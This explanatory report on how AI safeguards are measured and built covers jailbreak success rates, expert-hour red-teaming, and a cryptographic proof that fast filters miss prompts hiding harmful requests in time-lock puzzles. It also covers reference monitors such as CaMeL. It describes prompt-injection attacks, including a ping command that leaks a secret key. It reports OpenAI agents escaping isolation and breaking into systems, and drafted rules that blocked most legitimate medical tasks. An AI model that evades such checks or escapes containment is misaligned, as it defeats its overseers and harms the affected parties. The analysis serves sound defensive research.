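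Nasr and colleagues still see a limited use for detectors, which are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. But the attacks also got past several checks combined. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a similar result. A layered pipeline stopped every conventional attack on a set of weapons questions but failed 71% of the time against attacks designed for it, even though the team tolerated 15% false alarms, far more than a commercial service could. However, the team's models were probably much smaller than those that companies use.

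### Why one number holds for a HEPA filter but not for a detector

A HEPA rating and a detector's score both come from laboratory tests done before anyone knows what will arrive in use. The HEPA test measures penetration at or near the particle size that gets through most easily, so the result holds for every mixture of dust. A test on a list of known attacks gives only the average rate at which those attacks get through. Some attacks can get through far more often than that, and an adaptive attacker looks for them.

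Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 known attacks, so its published miss rate is 1%. An attacker who learns which ten it misses can send only those, and the detector will miss 100% of that person's attacks. By contrast, a HEPA filter would still stop about 99.97% of particles if a saboteur filled the duct with only the most penetrating ones.

Testers can't copy the HEPA method because text has no known counterpart to particle size. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour.

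There are also far too many possible inputs to test one by one. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million ways to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, and 500 more that experts assembled from the same blocks. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as chemistry or cyberattacks.

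For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations qualified, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The models and building blocks were the same in both tests, so the difference came from how the combinations were chosen, and a miss rate for text always depends on that choice.

Test results also depend on whether an attack is made in a single message or spread over a conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared the two and found that the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro differed by 55 percentage points. The rate against Nova Lite differed by 35 points in the opposite direction.

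Developers' own figures are averages of this kind. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in any subject. The 59% figure and this finding, read separately, give very different impressions of the model. They don't conflict, because the attacks were different and OpenAI may have been measuring the model's own refusals without the classifiers around it.

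An average is even less informative if the designer used known attacks to build the defence. Nasr and colleagues report that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### Retries and copies

Even if a check had a dependable miss rate, it would protect less against people than a filter with the same rate protects against dust. Suppose a check misses 3 attacks in 10,000, the fraction that a HEPA filter may pass at 0.3 µm. If each try is independent and has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

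1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 95% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 10,000 tries, the check could miss no more than about one attack in a million.

Real tries are not independent. Sending the same text to a fixed check gives the same result every time, and an attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. Making large numbers of tries is also practical. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute sent thousands of automated questions to an AI system that had refused to help, until it supplied a recipe for a lethal mixture.

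If 10,000 particles reach a HEPA filter, about three get through, and at least one almost certainly does. That hardly matters, because the harm from particles grows with the dose. If harm is proportional to dose, three particles do 0.03% of the harm of 10,000.

If a check stops 99.97% of jailbreak attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 tries can expect about three successes, but may need only one. The attacker can reuse a working jailbreak and also publish it. If 1,000 people copy it before the developer notices and blocks the method, the check may let through all 1,000 of their requests.

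Unlike dust, an attacker who fails repeatedly gives the operator a warning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions detecting and banning malicious users as one possible safeguard. Suppose the operator closes an account after ten flagged attempts. Each account then gives the attacker about a 0.3% chance of success, so reaching a 95% chance takes about 1,000 accounts instead of one, even though the check misses as much as before.

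### Safes rated in minutes

Makers of burglary-resistant safes have long had to rate their products against attackers who choose their method. A rating gives the number of minutes a safe withstands attack, not the percentage of burglars it stops. Under the American standard UL 687, each class specifies which tools testers use and which parts of the safe they attack. UL (2009), the testing organisation behind the standard, lists classes from TL-15, which covers 15 minutes of attack with tools on the door and front face, to TXTL-60X6, which covers 60 minutes with torches, explosives and tools on the door and body.

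According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a safe passes the TL-15 test if two skilled attackers with the manufacturer's drawings can neither open the door nor make a hole of at least six square inches in 15 minutes. The clock runs only while a tool is in use, so a burglary could take much longer. Safe and Vault Store, another seller, says the TL-30 test allows twice the time and adds power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. Testers may also take apart a safe of the same kind beforehand to see how it works.

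The safe's designer therefore gets no credit for secrecy, and Nasr and colleagues want the same rule for AI defences. A TL-15 label is good evidence that skilled people with ordinary tools need more than 15 minutes to get through the door. It doesn't cover the back of the safe, heavier equipment or a stolen combination, and a cleverer team might have been faster.

An owner can still use the rating to plan, for example by installing an alarm that brings guards within 15 minutes. A hole in one safe also opens only that safe, whereas a jailbreak may work for every customer of the same model.

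### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute measures AI safeguards in a similar way, by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They have found one for every system they have tested. The institute tested two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new attack for the second. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

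The institute's jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The two disguises that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 had made its answers much worse, but an attacker can evidently avoid that.

Protection varies between subjects as well as models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, Davies (2025) reports that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A safe can likewise have a rated door and a thin back, but its label tells the buyer which sides the testers attacked. The institute also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), which means a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is better protected.

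The institute's latest published jailbreak time is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. The Decoder reports that experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. A jailbreak time applies only to the version tested, and newer versions are not always stronger, as Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 shows.

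Expert hours also set an upper limit on the time an attack needs, whereas a safe rating sets a lower one. A safe earns a 15-minute label when attackers fail to open it in that time, so the label is evidence that 15 minutes is not enough. The institute stops the clock when its experts succeed, which shows that six hours of their work was enough, but someone else might have needed only one. Anthropic's report that nobody answered all eight questions in about 1,736 hours is closer to a safe rating, though those hours were spread over many people with different skills.

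Timm and colleagues measure effort as the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of their building blocks. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the random combinations nor the experts' combinations produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For these models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker searching at random would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

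The $58 figure is an upper limit on what a competent attacker needs to spend, because FAR.AI showed that a crude search is enough. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, but only for the same crude search. If 1,000 random trials find no successes, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean that some 300,000 of the 100 million combinations work. The test also excludes adaptive attacks, which are adjusted in response to the target's answers. FAR.AI therefore calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

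### A benchmark of known jailbreaks

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. Testers first grade the model's safety with ordinary harmful requests. They then grade it again using public, widely shared jailbreaks. The difference is the Resilience Gap, which MLCommons reports overall and for each type of hazard. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than in the ordinary test.

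Since the benchmark tests every model against the same kinds of attack, it allows comparisons that developers' private tests do not. But MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* does not name the systems, so buyers can't yet use the results to choose between them. The gap can also be misleading without the baseline. A model that falls from 99% safe answers to 79% is still much safer than one that falls from 60% to 55%, even though the first has a gap of 20 points and the second a gap of only 5.

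The benchmark uses known attacks much as the MERV test uses standard dust, but its results are a poorer guide to performance outside the test. A model's measured failure rate on public jailbreaks is a lower bound for those attacks and sets no upper limit on failures against new ones. Developers can also improve their score by patching the public attacks one by one, without making the next attack much harder to find.

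### Proofs that cover small changes

Certified robustness comes closest to the HEPA guarantee. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change of a specified kind can alter a classifier's answer. For an image x and a classifier f, it might establish that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far the pixels of the two images differ and ε is the largest difference covered. The proof holds against attacks nobody has thought of, however many times the attacker tries. Its weakness is that it covers only images very close to x. A new photograph of the same object from another angle will usually be much further away.

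Erase-and-check is a method for certifying a text check against a limited number of added words. Suppose the limit is 20 words at the end of a request. The software makes 21 versions of each request by removing 0 to 20 words from the end, runs an ordinary check on each, and blocks the request if the check flags any version. If someone adds up to 20 words to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original, so the system blocks the request as long as the ordinary check flags the original.

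This proof doesn't depend on how the ordinary check works, so it applies even to a learned check that nobody can interpret. But the ordinary check must run on 21 texts instead of one, and each run could raise a false alarm. If it flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the certified version flags 19%. The real increase should be smaller, because the 21 texts are nearly identical.

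Covering more kinds of change soon becomes impractical. If the 20 added words could be anywhere in a 100-word message, the software would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions. The certificate also guarantees nothing if the ordinary check misses the harmful request in its original form, or if someone rewords the whole request.

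## A proof that some models cannot be protected by a fast prompt filter

A certificate proves that a check will withstand certain changes to its input, but cryptographers have also proved that no fast check on prompts can protect some models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct a language model that obeys harmful requests hidden in ordinary-looking prompts. A filter much faster than the model cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones. The proof doesn't show that any model now in use behaves this way, and it doesn't cover several kinds of check.

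### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. While building the filter, its designers can try prompts on the model and see its responses, but they cannot use the model's weights or watch its internal computation.

Take any model M and any source G of innocent prompts, such as the questions of ordinary users. Ball and colleagues prove that there is another source, G′, and a modified model, M′, for which three things hold:

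1. Prompts from G′ make M′ give the answers that M would give to openly harmful requests.
2. On innocent prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.
3. No filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

The proof assumes that G produces a great variety of prompts, that harmful requests are rare among all possible messages, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are messages that anyone can read, but only after a long computation.

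Cryptographers call two sources "computationally indistinguishable" if no program within a given time limit can tell them apart much better than by guessing. The sources may still differ, and a program with more time might tell them apart.

This ties a filter's misses to its false alarms. Let m be the share of disguised prompts that it lets through, f the share of innocent prompts that it stops, and δ its small advantage over guessing. Then

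m + f ≥ 1 − δ.

If δ is 0.001 and the operators accept false alarms on 0.1% of innocent prompts, the filter misses at least 99.8% of the disguised ones. Adding a few more fast filters in series would not help, because together they are still one fast filter with the same limit. A HEPA filter does not have this trade-off, because it can stop harmless dust too without causing a problem.

In the theorem, a filter is "much faster" than the model if it takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is about the number of steps the model takes to produce each token and ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the puzzle. If t is a trillion, t^ε is a million for ε = 0.5 and about 63 billion for ε = 0.9. A filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model would take 100 billion, so the theorem would not cover it in either case.

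### A puzzle that takes time to solve

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced time-lock puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages "to the future". Their puzzle relies on repeated squaring. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, 2026) lists sealed-bid auctions and electronic voting among the uses of time-lock puzzles.

For a toy version, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 253:

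2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

The solution is 71. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one.

The puzzle's maker knows that 253 = 11 × 23 and can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴. Euler's theorem implies that 2²²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, because (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. The maker can therefore subtract 220 from the exponent without changing the remainder. Doing this four times leaves 2¹⁴⁴, which also has the remainder 71.

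The shortcut saves little work when the puzzle requires only ten squarings, but the reduced exponent stays below 220 no matter how many squarings the puzzle requires. For a million squarings, the reduced exponent is 56 and the solution is 163.

This toy example would not keep anything secret, since anyone can factor 253 and the remainders start to repeat after 20 steps. Real puzzles use a number n that is the product of two large primes. If n has 2,048 binary digits and the puzzle requires a billion squarings, the maker needs only about 3,000 multiplications. As far as anyone knows, a solver who can't factor n must do all billion squarings.

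Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut, though decades of experience suggest that they don't. A large quantum computer could break this version by factoring n, but researchers have built other puzzles on problems that quantum computers may not be able to solve. Ananth and Lin note that time-lock puzzles are impossible in an idealised setting where the only tool is a perfectly random scrambling function, so a puzzle needs a further assumption, and the filter theorem depends on that assumption too.

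### Who can afford which computation

A program that imitates users' questions uses random numbers to choose among suitable words. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, converts the puzzle into digits that look random, and gives the program those digits in place of the random numbers. The resulting prompt looks innocent because the program wrote it in the usual way.

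M′ works backwards from the prompt to the digits, does the billion squarings and unlocks the request. If it finds a harmful request, it answers that. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt as M would.

The filter can recover the digits too, because that step takes little computation and the proof holds even if the filter's designers know the whole method. But the filter can't tell whether the digits contain a puzzle without solving it. A filter that can run only a million squarings gets a thousandth of the way to the solution, which reveals nothing useful.

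Variety matters because the prompt must encode the puzzle. If n has 2,048 binary digits, the hidden string is at least 4,000 digits long. If each word choice encodes five of those digits, the prompt needs at least 800 words.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. These versions require someone to have built the key into the model, but they don't need time-lock puzzles. They defeat even filters slower than the model, as long as the filters can't break the encryption.

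### Harm that the answer does not reveal

An output filter reads the answer as well as the prompt. In the theorem above, M′ answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter that recognises a poison recipe could still block the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about output filters concerns harm that is hard to judge from the text, and their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

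The proof represents harm as a score that stands for what eventually happens in the world and that neither the model nor the filter can look up. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add that computing this score may take far longer than the model or the filter can run. Under this assumption, they construct a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

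In the proof, the answer contains a hidden puzzle whose solution determines the harm score, so the measure of harm is as artificial as the model. A discriminatory business plan may be hard to judge, but nobody has shown that finding its harm is as hard as solving such a puzzle. A reviewer with a list of the firm's clients might find the harm in an afternoon.

### What the proof implies for real models

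The theorem proves that some models are unfilterable, but not that every model is. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes from an MIT lecture by the paper's co-author Greg Gluch, states this directly. M′ is a new wrapper built around M, so the result does not show that attackers can jailbreak an arbitrary deployed model.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, reporting that jailbreaks will always exist if developers spend less computation on safety than on capability. Gluch told the magazine that the work gives a resounding no to the question of whether people can align models from outside without understanding how they work inside. That is fair if the question is whether one fast filter can protect every possible model, but the work doesn't settle whether a developer can protect a particular model.

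M′ is contrived, since no ordinary developer trains a model to search its users' word choices for puzzles. The 2025 paper argues that weaknesses that looked contrived to cryptographers have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case to steal over $60 million through programs on the Ethereum network. This shows that a contrived flaw can matter, but the paper does not count the contrived flaws that never led to an attack, so it does not establish how often they matter.

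The 2026 version makes a better argument. An outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's weights needs one that works for any model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out. Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to the weights. The argument is much weaker for a company guarding a model it trained itself.

Access to the weights may not be enough either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a hidden flaw in a classifier. In *Lecture 17*, Alam and Saalmann (2026) define such a flaw as undetectable if the honest and altered classifiers are computationally indistinguishable.

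### Intelligence, judgment and running time

Ball and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, meaning that weaker external judges cannot make a powerful, untrusted model safe. They apply the argument to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the plans of systems that do pursue them. Bengio's group accepts that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that a system able to judge a plan may not be able to devise it or carry it out.

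The proof concerns running time. M′ unlocks a prompt without using any of M's abilities, since squaring a number a billion times takes no understanding of language or harm. A filter that ran the same procedure would catch these prompts without being any more intelligent. Extending the proof to judgment requires assuming that a filter can recognise harm only by repeating much of the model's computation. This may be true for a plan whose effects take long reasoning to work out, but a filter can enforce a spending limit without repeating that computation.

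Interactive proofs are another counterexample. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes "self-proving models", which have to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier must reject false claims from every prover, however capable. A weak verifier can therefore check a strong system's answers if the system has to supply the evidence. The method needs a claim that can be stated exactly, such as the solution to an equation, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmless request.

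The 2026 version has a new title, and its abstract no longer mentions intelligence and judgment. It keeps the narrower conclusion that filters without access to a model's internals cannot ensure safety.

An air filter does not need this capability, because whether a fibre catches a particle depends on the particle's size and the airflow, not on what the particle would do in someone's lungs. A prompt does harm only through the model's response to it, so a prompt filter has to predict how a larger model will respond.

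### Two later arguments for limits

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) looks for such limits in real models. Its basic filter samples several answers to each prompt and releases the one that looks least risky. For the largest model in the results, with 120 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The paper calls this a plateau above zero, or "harm floor", although the last step still cut the share by a quarter. The filter scored risk by keywords, and an automatic rule also based on wording labelled the answers for harm, with no human check. The filter also had to release one of the model's answers, whereas a real check can refuse them all. Dutt and colleagues say their results don't make alignment impossible and the floors are not definitive.

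*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concludes more broadly that some prompts will evade any set of guardrails, even if the checker has no time limit. It adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. The proof, however, concerns statements of the form "every program that produces this prompt is longer than a given length," and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving such a statement. For example, a system that accepts only ten approved prompts has a finite set of rules, and no other prompt can get past them.

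Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the proof. NIST reports that he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating regularly, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more time and money than attackers can spend. The measurements in expert hours and dollars are attempts to estimate the time and money needed.

### Designs outside the theorem

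The theorem does not cover checks that read the model's activations, because it assumes the filter cannot see the model's internal computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guard models for this same limitation. Access to activations would help against M′, which solves the puzzle and then runs M on the harmful request. A probe trained to recognise such requests inside M would then have the activations it normally relies on. Someone who deliberately built a deceptive model could try to disguise that step too, so probes are not guaranteed to work even though the theorem does not rule them out.

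The theorem also does not rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald consider this unattractive because a filter that capable could replace the untrusted model and would itself need to be aligned. They add that attackers might still find inputs that fool it. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, nevertheless find tasks where ordinary defences fail but a defence that uses more computation at answer time succeeds.

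Another option is to rewrite every prompt before the model reads it. The puzzle in the proof depends on the exact choice of words, so a thorough paraphrase would destroy it without needing to detect it. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting can fail too, but only if some watermark (a hidden statistical mark in a text) can survive that kind of edit. They acknowledge that no known watermark survives every edit. Their proof for rewriting also assumes that the attacker and the model share a key.

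Developers can also restrict what users may enter. A form with 20 yes-or-no boxes carries 20 binary digits, far too few to hold a puzzle of 4,000 digits. It allows about a million different inputs, so testers could try them all. Users can't ask for anything the form doesn't offer, so this approach won't work for a general chatbot, but it could suit a system that books appointments.

A gate on actions can work without recognising a harmful prompt. A $500 spending limit would stop a hidden instruction to spend $5,000 even if no filter could have found it, but an instruction to spend $499 may succeed.

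## Fixed rules on what an AI agent may do

Developers can write rules like the $500 spending limit for an agent's other actions, such as which addresses it may email or which files it may change. Ordinary code can check each use of a tool against these rules, because an agent usually has a short list of tools, whereas people can phrase a request in endless ways. Of the checks around an AI model, this one is most like a filter cartridge, because nobody trains it and its behaviour doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

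### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force as a mechanism that allows or refuses each request a program makes to use protected data or equipment. The program must be unable to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to verify.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, applies the idea to AI. An operating system limits what each program can access because any program may be hostile. The researchers want developers to treat the model inside an agent the same way. The limits then hold whether the model has read a malicious web page, made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

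An action that doesn't pass through the monitor goes unchecked, like air that leaks around a filter. An agent can also tamper with the monitor, which dust can't do to a filter. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped isolation through shared infrastructure during internal tests with reduced safeguards. They then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

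### One email request from start to finish

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which puts a monitor of this kind around two language models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

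1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, with steps to fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted, because an outsider may have written it.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, and labels it untrusted because it came from the email.
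4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a fixed rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the user's settings already approve the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and to give the stranger's address as Bob's. The first instruction has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that wrote the program never received the email. The second may cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. The fixed rule then holds the message back, even if nobody recognises the attack.

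Willison had proposed the pair of models in 2023, but without labels on the data, so the reminder would have gone to the stranger. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's labels also record who may read each piece of data. A rule can therefore stop the agent from sending a private document to someone who has no right to see it.

The user remains a weak point, because someone who has to approve every unfamiliar address may start approving them without checking them. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this risk.

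### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a test suite for agents that handle tasks such as email, travel and banking. It has 97 tasks and 629 test cases for attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) gives CaMeL's published result as 77% of tasks solved, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Fixed rules can cause a much larger drop in the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models. The models solved 67% and 71% of the tasks with the rules off, but both solved only 37.5% with the rules on. Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate, but the reason for a large drop is clear. Some of the tasks ask the agent to pay a bill whose details are in a file, and a rule against letting untrusted text influence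 a payment blocks these legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the extra work of writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model. A weak model may never produce a working program. *CapLite* (2026) describes one case in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters made 30 calls without running a single tool.

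Most of the protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve. The labels and rules matter for the other 47.

They also found flaws in CaMeL's labels. The interpreter marks a variable as secret only if a step that depends on a secret actually changes it. Suppose a program changes a variable when the user's bank balance is low and leaves it alone otherwise. An unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but it isn't marked secret, so the interpreter allows an email that depends on it. This is harder to exploit because the attacker can't write the plan, but the flaw shows that a fixed check can fail through an ordinary programming error.

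### What a proof about the rules covers

CaMeL's rules are small Python functions. Rules written in a specialized rule language are easier to verify because the language can express less than Python. Cedar, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, has only two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. It allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, so it denies any request that matches no rule.

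Cedar's tools can compare two sets of rules over every possible request. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes how a compiler turns the rules into logical formulas and a solver determines whether one set permits anything that the other doesn't. If so, the solver produces an example. Suppose a company rewrites its refund rule and accidentally drops the condition that the customer bought something. Tests might miss the mistake, but the comparison would produce an example of a refund to someone who bought nothing, which only the new rules permit.

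This guarantee covers untested inputs, as a HEPA rating does, but it depends on correct formulas. Torlak (2026) notes in *SymCert* that subtle mistakes in translating rules into formulas are hard to catch through testing alone. SymCert therefore uses Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, to verify the analyses themselves. AWS already sells this kind of assurance for agents. The company says it used Lean to prove the correctness of the rule language in its AgentCore product (quoted in Computer Weekly, *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*).

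A correct rule can still fail if the code that applies it has a bug. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) lists several such bugs in commercial security gateways. In one, a management page accepted a message header as proof that the user had logged in, although an attacker could set that header. Cedar's engineers guard against bugs in their engine by running the same inputs through the engine and a Lean model of it, then comparing the answers. Iammongkol and colleagues instead generate the enforcement code from a specification and prove that, for every rule set, request and user session in their small language, the code accepts exactly what the rules permit.

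To make that proof possible, they allow only eight rules at a time and no wildcards in web addresses. They also assume that the compiler works and that the login system has assigned each user the right role. They say the proof shows that a policy is enforced faithfully, but not that the policy is secure.

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write theirs in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a list of facts. Their main example has this form:

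Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a).

A monitor labels an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, and it tracks secrecy the same way. If an agent reads a supplier's document, then an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider, the email is labeled both tainted and secret, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor would allow an email based only on a public document. On the AgentDojo benchmark, adding rules of this kind to a prompt that repeats the user's request cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7% to 62.5%.

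The monitor is certain to enforce the Datalog rules if it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. If the link between the supplier's document and the email were not recorded, for example, the email would not be marked as tainted.

Checking actions one at a time can block a forbidden action, but it can't ensure that a required action eventually happens. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check CaMeL's whole plan before it runs. Under one of their rules for a security team, an agent that opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or pass it on. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how often it matters.

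*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a broader result. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, an injection can't reveal anything to an attacker that the planned task wouldn't have revealed. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's replies affect when the model obeys. It covers what the attacker learns from the content and order of messages.

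Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every action also meets this definition of security, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job. A task that requires a reply after reading an email would fail if the monitor had withdrawn the email tool. Another option is to ask the user to approve the exact message, which prevents an injection from sending anything else. Approving only the next use of the email tool is less safe, because an injected message can use up that approval.

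These proofs cannot show that a rule is missing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but not for the network command "ping". Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read a secret key and include it in the server name that ping looked up, which would send the key to the attacker. A correct proof that the software followed its list of approved commands would not have helped, because ping was on the list.

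### Rules that a language model drafts

Writing the rules takes time. An earlier team, working by hand, had turned only 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for agents that handle medical records into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model draft versions in the policy language Cedar. The drafts covered more of the policy. Ordinary software checked them for errors and contradictions, and another language model judged whether they matched the original text.

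Rules drafted by a language model can look correct and still be wrong. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked a model to translate 372 written access rules into Rego, another rule language, with a single prompt. Only 15.3% of the results passed all their tests. Breaking the job into steps with checks in between raised this to 50.3%. With the single prompt, 62.5% of the rules meant to forbid something didn't properly forbid it, although that figure may come from very few examples. Other drafts allowed too much. For example, a permission for "the assigned nurse" could become a permission for every nurse, and the code would still compile.

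Vatsa and colleagues show how such a mistake can escape every later check. In their example, a musician lets band members download her new album. If the software records only that a user has the role "band member", a member of any band can download it. Later checks rely on the same records, which don't distinguish one band from another. In AutoCedar, a reviewer, either a person or another model, therefore approves the vocabulary and each small condition before a model writes the rules. Its rules exactly matched the reference version in 89% of 200 test cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote them directly.

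A second model can also look for mistakes. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted. Genuine errors were harder to find. Of 31 in the extracted rules, one model combined with fixed checks found 26, another with the same checks found 24, and both missed 4. If their misses were unrelated, they would have shared only one or two. The two models tend to miss the same things, like filters made of the same paper.

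Drafted rules can also be too strict. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary medical tasks through their Cedar rules, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that blocked most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. The benchmark has no safety policy, so its agents had no reason to take these steps. The team was measuring how much of the policy the rules covered. It warns that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too often.

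A rule that a language model drafted is still a fixed check, like the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*. Any mistakes the model made in the rule apply to every request until someone notices them.

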